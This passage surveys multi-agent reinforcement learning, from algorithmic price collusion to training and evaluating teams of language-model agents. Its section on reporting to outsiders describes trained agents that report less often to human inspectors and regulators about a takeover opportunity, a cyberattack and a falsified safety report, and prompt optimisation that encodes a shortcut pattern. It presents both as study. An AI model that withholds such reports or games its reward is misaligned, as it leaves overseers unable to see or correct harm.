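Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products. Each firm's Q-learning algorithm chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price of about 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price of about 1.92. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each algorithm had to learn 3,375 Q-values across 225 states. To explore, each algorithm chose a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ after $t$ periods. A session ended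 once both algorithms' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

The researchers measured profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is a firm's average profit after training, $\pi^N$ is its profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ is its profit at the monopoly price. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, $\Delta$ ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, $\Delta$ was 85%, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price. $\Delta$ fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

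To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable, and on average they reduced the discounted profit of the algorithm that made them by 3% to 4%. Profits were also much closer to the competitive level when the algorithms had no memory or heavily discounted future profits, as expected in theory if high prices depend on punishment.

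### Punishment or too little exploration?

Alternatively, an algorithm might keep its price high because it stopped experimenting before it found a profitable way to undercut. Economists call collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it and "spurious" if the algorithms have failed to find a better response. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed the high prices of independent Q-learning to imperfect exploration. It also derives conditions under which high prices persist when experimentation is limited.

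Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' environment, switched off learning and calculated each algorithm's best response to its partner. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as before. But an algorithm that could plan a whole sequence of prices would have earned 17.5% more on average, and both algorithms were already playing a best response in only one pair.

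The supposed punishment also had little to do with undercutting. When the researchers forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same final prices or cycle, so the return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of a strategy for restoring cooperation. A real threat did not deter most of the algorithms either. When the opponent charged a high price until undercut and then competed forever, 77% undercut it within four periods. The algorithms also did not carry a general strategy to new partners. When the researchers paired algorithms from different runs, most of the price increase disappeared.

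Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, which seems hard to reconcile with one pair in 1,024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test checked only single departures from the learned policy, whereas theirs allowed the deviating algorithm to change its whole plan. They also trained their algorithms differently, for a fixed two million steps with regular resets. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best response still gained 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests training length explains only part of the gap.

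Current evidence therefore suggests that learned punishment only partly explains the high prices. The algorithms do learn reactions that make a brief price cut unprofitable, but those reactions would not deter an opponent that planned ahead. High prices survive largely because neither algorithm tries the sequences of prices that would earn it more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that high prices can also arise without punishment, when firms repeatedly estimate demand from a flawed model and then choose the best price, even if they experiment independently.

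### How much this matters for real markets

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Competing firms would also have to start the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and set of prices. They think this much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing.

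Newer algorithms weaken the objection about speed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that can choose any price in a range and applies what it learns about one price to similar prices. The algorithm could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. If prices change every hour, that is about six years instead of more than a century. In 36% of tests, the other firm's reaction made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Frick calls these prices mutual best responses, but a longer deviation might still be profitable, as it was against the Q-learning algorithms.

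Comparisons with human sellers suggest that algorithms can weaken competition. Werner (2025) put human sellers and self-learning algorithms in the same simulated markets in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

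There is also evidence from real markets. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms but didn't change significantly when only one did. The rise took a couple of years, which is consistent with gradual learning. However, higher margins alone can't show whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts or had just stopped trying them.

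The right remedy depends on why prices stay high. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to an algorithm's learning rule so that collusion based on threats can't be a stable outcome. That guarantee doesn't cover prices that stay high because no algorithm has tested a better response. Separating the algorithms or retraining them with new partners would disrupt those prices, but perhaps only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals and let them continue learning, profit gains fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered.

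## Training teams of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when it can act on what it reads, for example by calling a search engine, running code or messaging another agent. Developers often run several agents on one task and have them split up a research question, write different parts of a program or check each other's answers. Most early teams of agents relied on written instructions alone. Reinforcement learning can train agents to work together, but the problems described in the earlier sections are harder to solve in this setting.

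Episodes are long, and some described below last more than five hours. The reward often arrives only at the end, when a program or another model grades the final result. The agents are often copies of one model with different instructions, so an update that helps one role changes all the others. Agents may also create more agents during an episode, so the size of the team depends on the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) extends the Dec-POMDP, the usual model of a team, with actions that start and stop agents.

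### Comparing attempts at the same task

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, does without a critic. It runs the same task several times and measures how far each attempt's reward $R_g$ lies from the group's mean $\bar R$, in standard deviations $\sigma_R$:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

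The simplest team version gives an attempt's advantage to every token (word or word fragment) that any agent wrote during it. MAGRPO, which Amato and four colleagues introduced in 2025, applies group-relative advantages this way. A useless message in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the message that solved the problem, and only a large number of attempts can separate the two. If nine agents contribute equally and independently to the variation in reward, each agent's behaviour explains only a ninth of it. Methods that assign credit more finely are rare, and only one among the 84 works in Zhang's survey explicitly estimates how much an individual message contributed.

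### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's report on its model of that name, describes a way to avoid training the agents jointly. One agent, the orchestrator, divides a task, creates subagents to work on the parts in parallel and combines their results. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model. Training updates only the orchestrator, which treats the subagents' answers as observations.

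The Kimi Team chose this design to avoid unclear credit assignment and unstable training. Because the subagents are frozen, the orchestrator also does not face other agents whose behavior changes as they learn, as independent learners do. It therefore has a single-agent problem, except for one planned change partway through training, when larger subagents replace the small ones used early on to save compute.

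The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ depends on how many of their subtasks they complete.

The parallel bonus is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. Delegation is like action A in the climbing game, because it raises the reward only when the other parts of the plan are also right. Suppose working alone scores 0.5, clumsy delegation 0.4 and skilful delegation 0.7. An orchestrator that starts out clumsy will stop delegating before it becomes skilful. A bonus of 0.2 raises the score for clumsy delegation to 0.6, so the orchestrator keeps delegating and can improve.

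The same bonus encourages spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The finish reward discourages this, but an orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks. The Kimi Team therefore lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, until the reward depends only on the result.

A limit on time also favours parallel work. The Kimi Team measures time in critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each stage:

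$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

$S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number subagent $i$ takes. If the orchestrator spends one step launching three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage takes 31 critical steps. Dividing the same 52 subagent steps into 17, 17 and 18 reduces the total to 19. Adding a subagent lowers the number of critical steps only if it shortens the longest part.

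On searches that cover many sources, the trained system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the items found, was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. These results are evidence that the orchestrator learned to delegate usefully, but they don't show whether trained subagents would have done better than frozen ones.

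### Training the whole team on one reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained all the agents together. An agent called the CEO plans the work and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same 120-billion-parameter model and share files and a message board, and the specialists can talk to each other as well as to the CEO. Each attempt earns one total reward. The method computes the attempt's advantage within a group of up to 16 attempts and applies it to every token that any agent wrote. It distinguishes between the agents' work only through small penalties for faulty tool calls.

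If time is unlimited, a shared reward gives agents no reason to work in parallel, because one agent working alone could earn just as much. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt after a set time and counted only the reward earned by then. The limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five hours at the final step, step 200. They favoured tasks that reward partial progress, such as programs that pass some of their tests or games that award points along the way. Otherwise, with attempts stopped early, every attempt would often have earned zero.

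The curriculum also sampled more often from environments where rewards were changing quickly, and from tasks where attempts at the same problem had produced very different results. Training covered 147 environments. A fifth of the attempts used a single agent, and the rest carried a penalty if the CEO hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. Both designs therefore needed some pressure against working alone, so the use of large teams in training is not evidence that they helped the model.

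Over the 200 steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them. Because this average covers four team sizes, including a single agent, it doesn't measure how much teamwork contributed to the model's improvement.

The teams changed how they worked. In software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Other specialists read a lead engineer's work 15 times as often as they read other colleagues' work. One agent reviewed another's work in 67% of attempts, up from 40%. Coordination took 12% of working time in teams with one specialist and 30% in teams with eight.

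### Teamwork or more thinking?

A team also writes far more text than one agent, which could raise its score without any cooperation. Zarov and colleagues tested this with two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model picked the best answer. The table gives percentage scores for some of the benchmarks and the average over all 14 benchmarks that had every comparison.

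| Benchmark | One agent | Team, up to eight hires | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Web-style search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
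| Hard software fixes (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

The team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. It did clearly worse on the command-line and software-fixing tasks, and slightly worse on one mathematics test and one set of long research problems. Team size was part of the problem, since a team with at most two hires scored 35.3% on the software-fixing tasks. In a separate bankroll-management test, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the large team lost 23%.

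Where the team did better, longer thinking by one agent recovered about four fifths of the gain, so most of the improvement in scores came from extra computation. The team's clearer advantage was speed. The single agent with the same number of tokens took about three times as long, and the eight separate agents took nearly twice as long. These times are calculated assuming fixed processing speeds, so they describe how much work had to happen in sequence, and real delays would vary.

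Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so it is unclear whether training as a team produced a better model than ordinary training would have. Two other models, which had not trained with these tools, did worse as a team than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This suggests that practice mattered, although the researchers note that those models may have struggled with the unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation.

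### A smaller experiment

Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) explains how to train a small team in about five hours on two graphics cards, for roughly \$50. The task comes from Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*. Four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model each receive a private number from 1 to 99. The team succeeds if any of them submits all four numbers in order, so they have to send their own number, read the others and notice when the list is complete. The reward is

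$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875. A failed attempt earns nothing however short it was, so giving up early brings no benefit.

*Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports a larger run with 75 updates on eight graphics cards. The success rate rose from 6.56% in the first five updates to 82.34% in the last five, and the team solved 26 of 32 new problems. The agents sent more messages but wrote 37.4% fewer tokens in total. A 50-update run of the cheaper version reached 60.9% on new problems.

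No agent can solve this task alone, so it tests whether a team can learn to share information. Jha and colleagues used a second task to test whether communication beats independent work. Each agent explored its own copy of the same maze, and the team succeeded if any of them found the exit. Under the same training and token limits, six communicating agents beat six independently trained ones by about seven percentage points. With four agents, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

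Messages helped by keeping agents from searching the same places. Novelty rewards, described in the section on team exploration, address the same problem. Agents that couldn't communicate tended to try the first door on the list, and often failed if the exit lay behind the third. Communicating agents claimed different branches, and their success rate hardly depended on where the exit was. However, they first needed demonstrations of how to explore. Without these, training gave the team no significant advantage over independent agents.

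Larger teams need more reliable communication. If an agent correctly receives and records each teammate's number 95% of the time, it has a complete list 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of 16. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four, which kept an advantage over the alternatives when enlarged to up to 12 members but struggled with 16. The study used small models and only one training run per condition.

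### Is freezing necessary?

*Avalon-M1* and *s³* show that language-model agents can learn together from a shared reward, so freezing the subagents is not always necessary. This fits the earlier finding that PPO agents with a shared network do well in StarCraft without elaborate credit assignment. Neither result shows that joint training is better, because the systems differ in too many other ways.

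Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and Avalon-M1 has 120 billion. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents. Its subagents return an answer to the orchestrator, while Avalon-M1's specialists stay for the whole task and talk to each other. The training tasks and benchmarks also differ. Neither group made the direct comparison of training the same system both ways.

Avalon-M1's training also depended on large batches. Each update used 200 groups of attempts at first and up to 900 later, or roughly 3,200 to 14,400 attempts. Zarov and colleagues are unsure whether the method would work with hundreds of agents. The Kimi Team's concern about credit assignment could therefore be justified at its scale, even though training worked for nine agents without solving that problem.

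Freezing the subagents seems the safer choice when there are many of them and they already do their subtasks well, but it is a poor choice when the subagents themselves have to learn how to cooperate. In the number task, an orchestrator could learn to ask a frozen teammate for its number, but it could not train the teammate to send it.

### When roles see different rewards

Group-relative training can become unstable when agents take part in different attempts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trace this to the use of one mean and one standard deviation for the whole team. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be these team-wide values, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ the values for the steps in which agent $k$ was active. The typical squared size of the agent's gradient is then multiplied by about

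$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a team solves a problem in 15 of 16 attempts. It calls a repair agent in two of the attempts, once in each, and one of those two is the failure. The factor for the repair agent is 7.5. Its call in the successful attempt gets an advantage of only 0.26, and its call in the failed attempt gets −3.87, mostly because the team calls it when an attempt is already going badly.

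Feng and colleagues' solution is to compare each agent only with itself:

$$A_k = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The repair agent's success and failure then get advantages of 1 and −1, and the factor is 1. In tests with role-based teams, this method raised average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search, and largely eliminated sudden jumps in gradient size. But an agent that rarely acts still learns from very few examples, and it learns nothing from a group in which it acts in only one attempt. The method also doesn't separate the contributions of agents that take part in the same attempts, so it would change little in the number task, where all four agents take part every time.

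Separate averages for each role also matter in self-play. Suppose one model plays both sides of a game and the first player wins 60% of the time. A common average of 50% makes the model's moves as first player look good and its moves as second player look bad, even if it plays both sides equally well. Feng and colleagues name SPIRAL and MARSHAL as examples of language-model self-play, which needs little human labelling. They note that such methods often involve only two agents, so it is unclear how far the results apply to larger teams.

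### When one agent pays and another benefits

Rewarding each agent for its own results would make credit clearer, but it can remove the reason to help. In Jha and colleagues' number task, an agent rewarded only for its own correct list gains nothing from sending its number to the others. Agents trained this way learned to wait for the others' numbers, and many eventually stopped sending theirs. They succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 93% for agents trained with a shared reward. In the maze, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones.

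Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams. In Bengt Holmström's model, an action may add $\Delta Y$ to the team's output at a cost $c$ to the agent that takes it. If the agent receives only a share $\alpha$ of the output, it has no reason to act when

$$\alpha\,\Delta Y < c < \Delta Y$$

even though the team as a whole would gain.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game in which an agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee to find a hidden danger in another agent's task and warn about it. In a version with a scripted partner, the warning leads to a team success worth 1. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that checks gives up 0.45 in total, including the 0.35 it could have earned from the question, so it benefits only if its share of the team's reward exceeds 45%. With a 40% share, the agent would lose 0.05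 by checking, although the team would gain 0.55.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely. Across nine fees, it began to check at a share that was on average within 0.013 of the predicted threshold. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs. The models received no further training for these tests, so the results show that models already differ in how they respond to such incentives.

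Optimising for team success can also make agents check less often. In Malenfant's main game, the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. An automatic method for improving prompts raised Muse Spark 1.1's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it checked fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The improved prompts had encoded the pattern, so success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, and to zero when he reversed it.

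His alternative, CREDIT, uses pairs of cases that look the same but have different hidden dangers, and compares runs with and without a check. A fixed guess can't be right in both cases, so prompts earn credit only if checking improves the outcome. Models optimised this way kept checking when the pattern changed, although the smaller open models still often failed to use the warnings.

### Reporting to people outside the team

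A shared reward solves the moral hazard problem only for benefits included in the reward. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in three scenarios where agents could alert humans to a problem, with 30 runs at each of ten points in training. Agents almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves, but reporting fell persistently in two of the scenarios.

In one scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee, but none did. At step 50, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards this happened in at most 7% of runs. In the second scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. The share of runs with a report to the evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to 20% at step 100 and to zero by the end. In the third, a company wanted engineers to sign a falsified safety report. The share who reported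 this to the regulator fell from 68% to a low of 36%, then recovered to 53%, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of runs until step 180, but this fell to 70% at step 200. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. That would fit Malenfant's game, since reporting takes time and benefits people whose interests the team's reward does not include.

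The declines in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios are too large to be chance. Without a model trained alone on the same tasks, however, it is unclear whether the shared reward caused them or whether any long training on task results would have had the same effect. Zarov and colleagues plan to test whether rewarding reports to outsiders reverses the declines.

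## Checking whether the training worked

For a single agent in a fixed environment, a rising reward curve means the policy is improving. With several agents, the curve also depends on what the others have learned. In self-play, both sides use the same policy, so each wins half its games on average (counting a draw as half a win), however well the policy plays.

A team's return rises as the team improves, but it can also rise because the agents have settled on a private convention. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, four agents earned rewards for predicting each other's actions. Agents with memory and observations scored 9.97. Agents with no observations still scored about 9, because they had learned to act predictably. Replacing two of the four agents with fixed-policy agents lowered the score of 9.97 to 4.80.

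Private conventions matter less in two-player zero-sum games. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes that optimal policies in these games are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. Researchers therefore need to test competitive agents for weaknesses and cooperative agents with partners they didn't train with.

### Attacking a frozen policy

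Exploitability measures how much an opponent playing a best response could gain. Once a policy is frozen, its opponent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so a standard algorithm can train an attacker:

1. Freeze the policy, including any search it uses during play.
2. Train a new attacker against it in each seat, using several random seeds and more than one algorithm.
3. Measure each attacker's average payoff in fresh games and keep the highest for each seat.
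4. Report the result along with how much training the attacker needed.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average the two seats:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac12\left(u_1(b_1,\pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1,b_2)\right)$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the best responses in each seat. The payoffs add up to zero, so the calculation doesn't require the value of the game. If a rock-paper-scissors agent plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, an attacker that always plays Paper wins 0.25 a round on average, so the exploitability is 0.25.

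Match results can hide serious flaws in an agent. In Leduc poker, a very small version of the game, an ordinary actor-critic agent was slightly easier to exploit than one that played at random. A program very close to equilibrium beat the actor-critic agent by only 0.72 a game, when a best response would have won about 2.39. Equilibrium play doesn't target an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it only breaks even against an agent that always plays Rock. Trained attackers found 93% of the actor-critic agent's true exploitability.

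A learned attack gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, so a failed attack proves little. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat an early version of their agent but not later ones, probably because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The later agent was still far from perfect, since it couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. The result also depends on the algorithm used to train the attacker. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained attackers for a repeated game based on rock-paper-scissors. One algorithm did no better than random play in all five test scenarios, while another got strong results.

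A successful attack also needs inspection. In Go, the attacker learned to exploit the simulator's scoring rule, which counted dead stones that human players would have removed, so it won games that people would have scored as losses. The more the Go agent searched before each move, the longer the attacker took to find this exploit, so the attacker's training time is worth reporting.

Attacks can also help detect cycling, because exploitability stays high while the policy keeps changing. Playing the current version against every saved version takes less compute and can reveal cycles like the one in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, where version 4 beats version 3 but loses to version 2. *ApproxED* (2023) also uses learned best responses during training, adjusting policies to lower their estimated exploitability.

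### Pairing agents from separate runs

A team needs a different test, called cross-play. Researchers train several teams with the same method but different random seeds, then have agents from each run play with agents from every other run. The scores form a matrix, and the diagonal shows how well each team plays with its own partners.

The scores below are invented. Two robots can earn up to 10 points, and the row gives the run that supplied the first robot.

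| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Run 2 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Run 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Run 4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.5 |

The diagonal averages 8.75 and the other entries average 3.2, so most of the teams' success depends on having the right partner. The individual entries show that runs 1 and 2 found compatible conventions, run 3 found an equally good but incompatible one, and run 4 settled on a worse one. The 12 entries off the diagonal come from only four runs, so they are not independent, and an estimate of uncertainty should resample whole runs.

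*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports such matrices for Hanabi, using 12 runs per method and 10,000 games per pair. The standard self-play agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own partners but only 2.52 with partners from other runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

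High cross-play scores don't guarantee success with other kinds of partner, because agents trained with the same code and network may learn similar conventions. One Hanabi agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but 9.15 with 20 members of a board-game club. Varying the network design as well as the seed is therefore worthwhile.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.9. Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine, but agents from separate runs choose the same one only about a ninth of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from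 the rest.

Other-play trains agents to make that choice by randomly relabelling the partner's view of the game:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))$$

$J$ is the team's expected return, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping the nine equal levers or the card colours in Hanabi. A convention such as "blue means play your first card" fails in training because the partner may see blue as red. The same relabelling can test a finished team after a single training run. If the team's score drops sharply when one agent's labels change, its convention depends on those labels.

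Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task, in which agents predicted whether their cards were playable. The table shows average Hanabi scores.

| Training method | With own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The best agent trained with both methods averaged 15.75 points with the board-game players, compared with 9.15 for the self-play agent. The result is encouraging but preliminary, since each person played only one game with each agent.

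Other-play doesn't remove every convention. One Hanabi agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, where 100 agents guessed whether a statement was true. Agents rewarded for agreeing with their neighbours learned to give the same answer every time, before any discussion. Randomly swapping "true" and "false" stopped this, but agents could still agree to always follow their private evidence, or always contradict it, so the researchers had to hide that evidence as well.

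The method also requires a list of symmetries in advance. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that in the cooking game Overcooked, these depend on the kitchen's layout. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) observes that agents trained this way can still fail with partners that use special conventions. A team that will work with people or older software therefore needs testing with them.

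### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot 2.0 provides a standard procedure for such tests, with more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Developers can train their agents in a game as much as they like, but the agents don't meet their test partners during training. The scenarios either add a few unfamiliar agents to a trained group or place a few trained agents among a majority of unfamiliar ones. In one scenario, four agents that prefer red berries join 12 that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when everyone plants the same colour, so the newcomers do best by planting green too.

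The main score is the trained agents' average return. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring the strangers' return, which would expose extortion. In their baseline tests, several standard algorithms scored close to random play in the cooking games and in a capture-the-flag game.

Scores should be compared with a sensible baseline. Melting Pot rescales them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the Coin Game, random play was so bad that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, a random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of its competent partners' way.

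### Exploration off and on

Exploration can make the worse of two teams score higher. In the climbing game, a team that has settled on B earns 7 per play, and a team that has settled on C earns 5. If each agent makes a random choice 10% of the time, the averages become 4.44 for B and 4.50 for C, because a single stray A lowers the B team's reward so much.

Policies are best compared with exploration off, but the score with exploration on shows how well they cope with mistakes. A large gap between the two scores is a warning if the agents will have unreliable partners or faulty equipment.

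Tests should switch off the exploration added for training but keep the action probabilities that the agents have learned, because some policies need randomness. A matching-pennies agent that plays Heads 51% of the time is hard to exploit, but if the test always takes its most likely action, it plays Heads every time and loses to any opponent that notices. In the telegram game, the best policy for identical agents is for each to send only occasionally, so if each takes its most likely action, nobody sends and the team earns nothing.

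### Freezing all agents but one

When returns fluctuate, this test shows whether the other agents' learning is responsible:

1. Save every agent's policy and training state during the unstable period.
2. Continue training from that point with all agents learning.
3. Return to the saved point and continue with only one agent learning.
4. Repeat for each agent, using several random seeds.

If the fluctuations stop in step 3, they came from the other agents' learning. If they continue, the agent's own learning rate, inaccurate value estimates or random rewards are more likely causes. The frozen agents should keep exploring at the same rate. Otherwise the test changes two things at once, as the router experiment in the section on independent learners did.

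Freezing an agent identifies a cause but doesn't produce a good policy. In matching pennies, if the column agent is frozen at 60% Heads, the row agent soon learns to play Heads every time. Its reward curve settles, but its policy is as exploitable as possible. Freezing also doesn't reveal a poor equilibrium, such as B–B in the climbing game. A better check for that is to start the agents from another run's higher-scoring policies and see whether they keep them.

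After a sudden collapse in return, it also helps to restore the agents' earlier versions one at a time. If restoring one agent brings the return back, that agent's update is the likely cause. If the return comes back only after restoring all of them, the agents have probably moved to a different convention together.

A similar comparison can show whether an agent that seems idle is contributing. The tester replaces it with one that does nothing and checks whether the team's return falls. If it doesn't, the tester retrains the original agent while keeping its teammates' policies fixed. If the return then improves, the agent had failed to learn something useful. If not, the team may have more members than it needs, or the teammates may have to change their behaviour too.

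The return alone may not reveal an idle agent. *Coordination Matters* found that teams with nearly identical returns could coordinate very differently. In its task-allocation test, when several agents choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the rest lose a turn. The researchers count the conflicts, the lost turns and the number of different tasks the agents take on. They warn that few conflicts may only mean that the agents are doing little. Zhang complains that most benchmarks for language-model teams report only task success, and recommends also reporting the speed-up over working serially and the share of subagents doing useful work.

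### What audits of the benchmarks found

The reliability of these tests depends on the tasks they use. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the original StarCraft benchmark, where each agent received only the time step and its own identity number. The agents could not see friends or enemies, so they could learn only a fixed schedule of actions. On several maps they did as well as agents with full observations, because the same units started in the same places every time.

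Agents of this kind failed completely on only four maps. Three of those maps, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, appear in the earlier comparison of PPO and QMIX, so part of that comparison does test whether agents use their observations.

SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions, and uses the game's real sight and attack ranges. With these changes, agents without observations failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO struggled on a harder version that often hides an enemy from every agent except the first to spot it. On the standard SMACv2 maps, independent PPO and MAPPO still performed almost identically, although each had only three runs.

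In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) audited 37 scenarios with ten runs each and found that memory significantly improved returns in only 16. They also checked whether one agent's private information helped predict a teammate's actions beyond what the teammate itself knew. It did in one of five layouts in the original Overcooked and in nine of 11 in OvercookedV2, which deliberately hides information from some agents. Memory still did not significantly improve returns in any OvercookedV2 layout.

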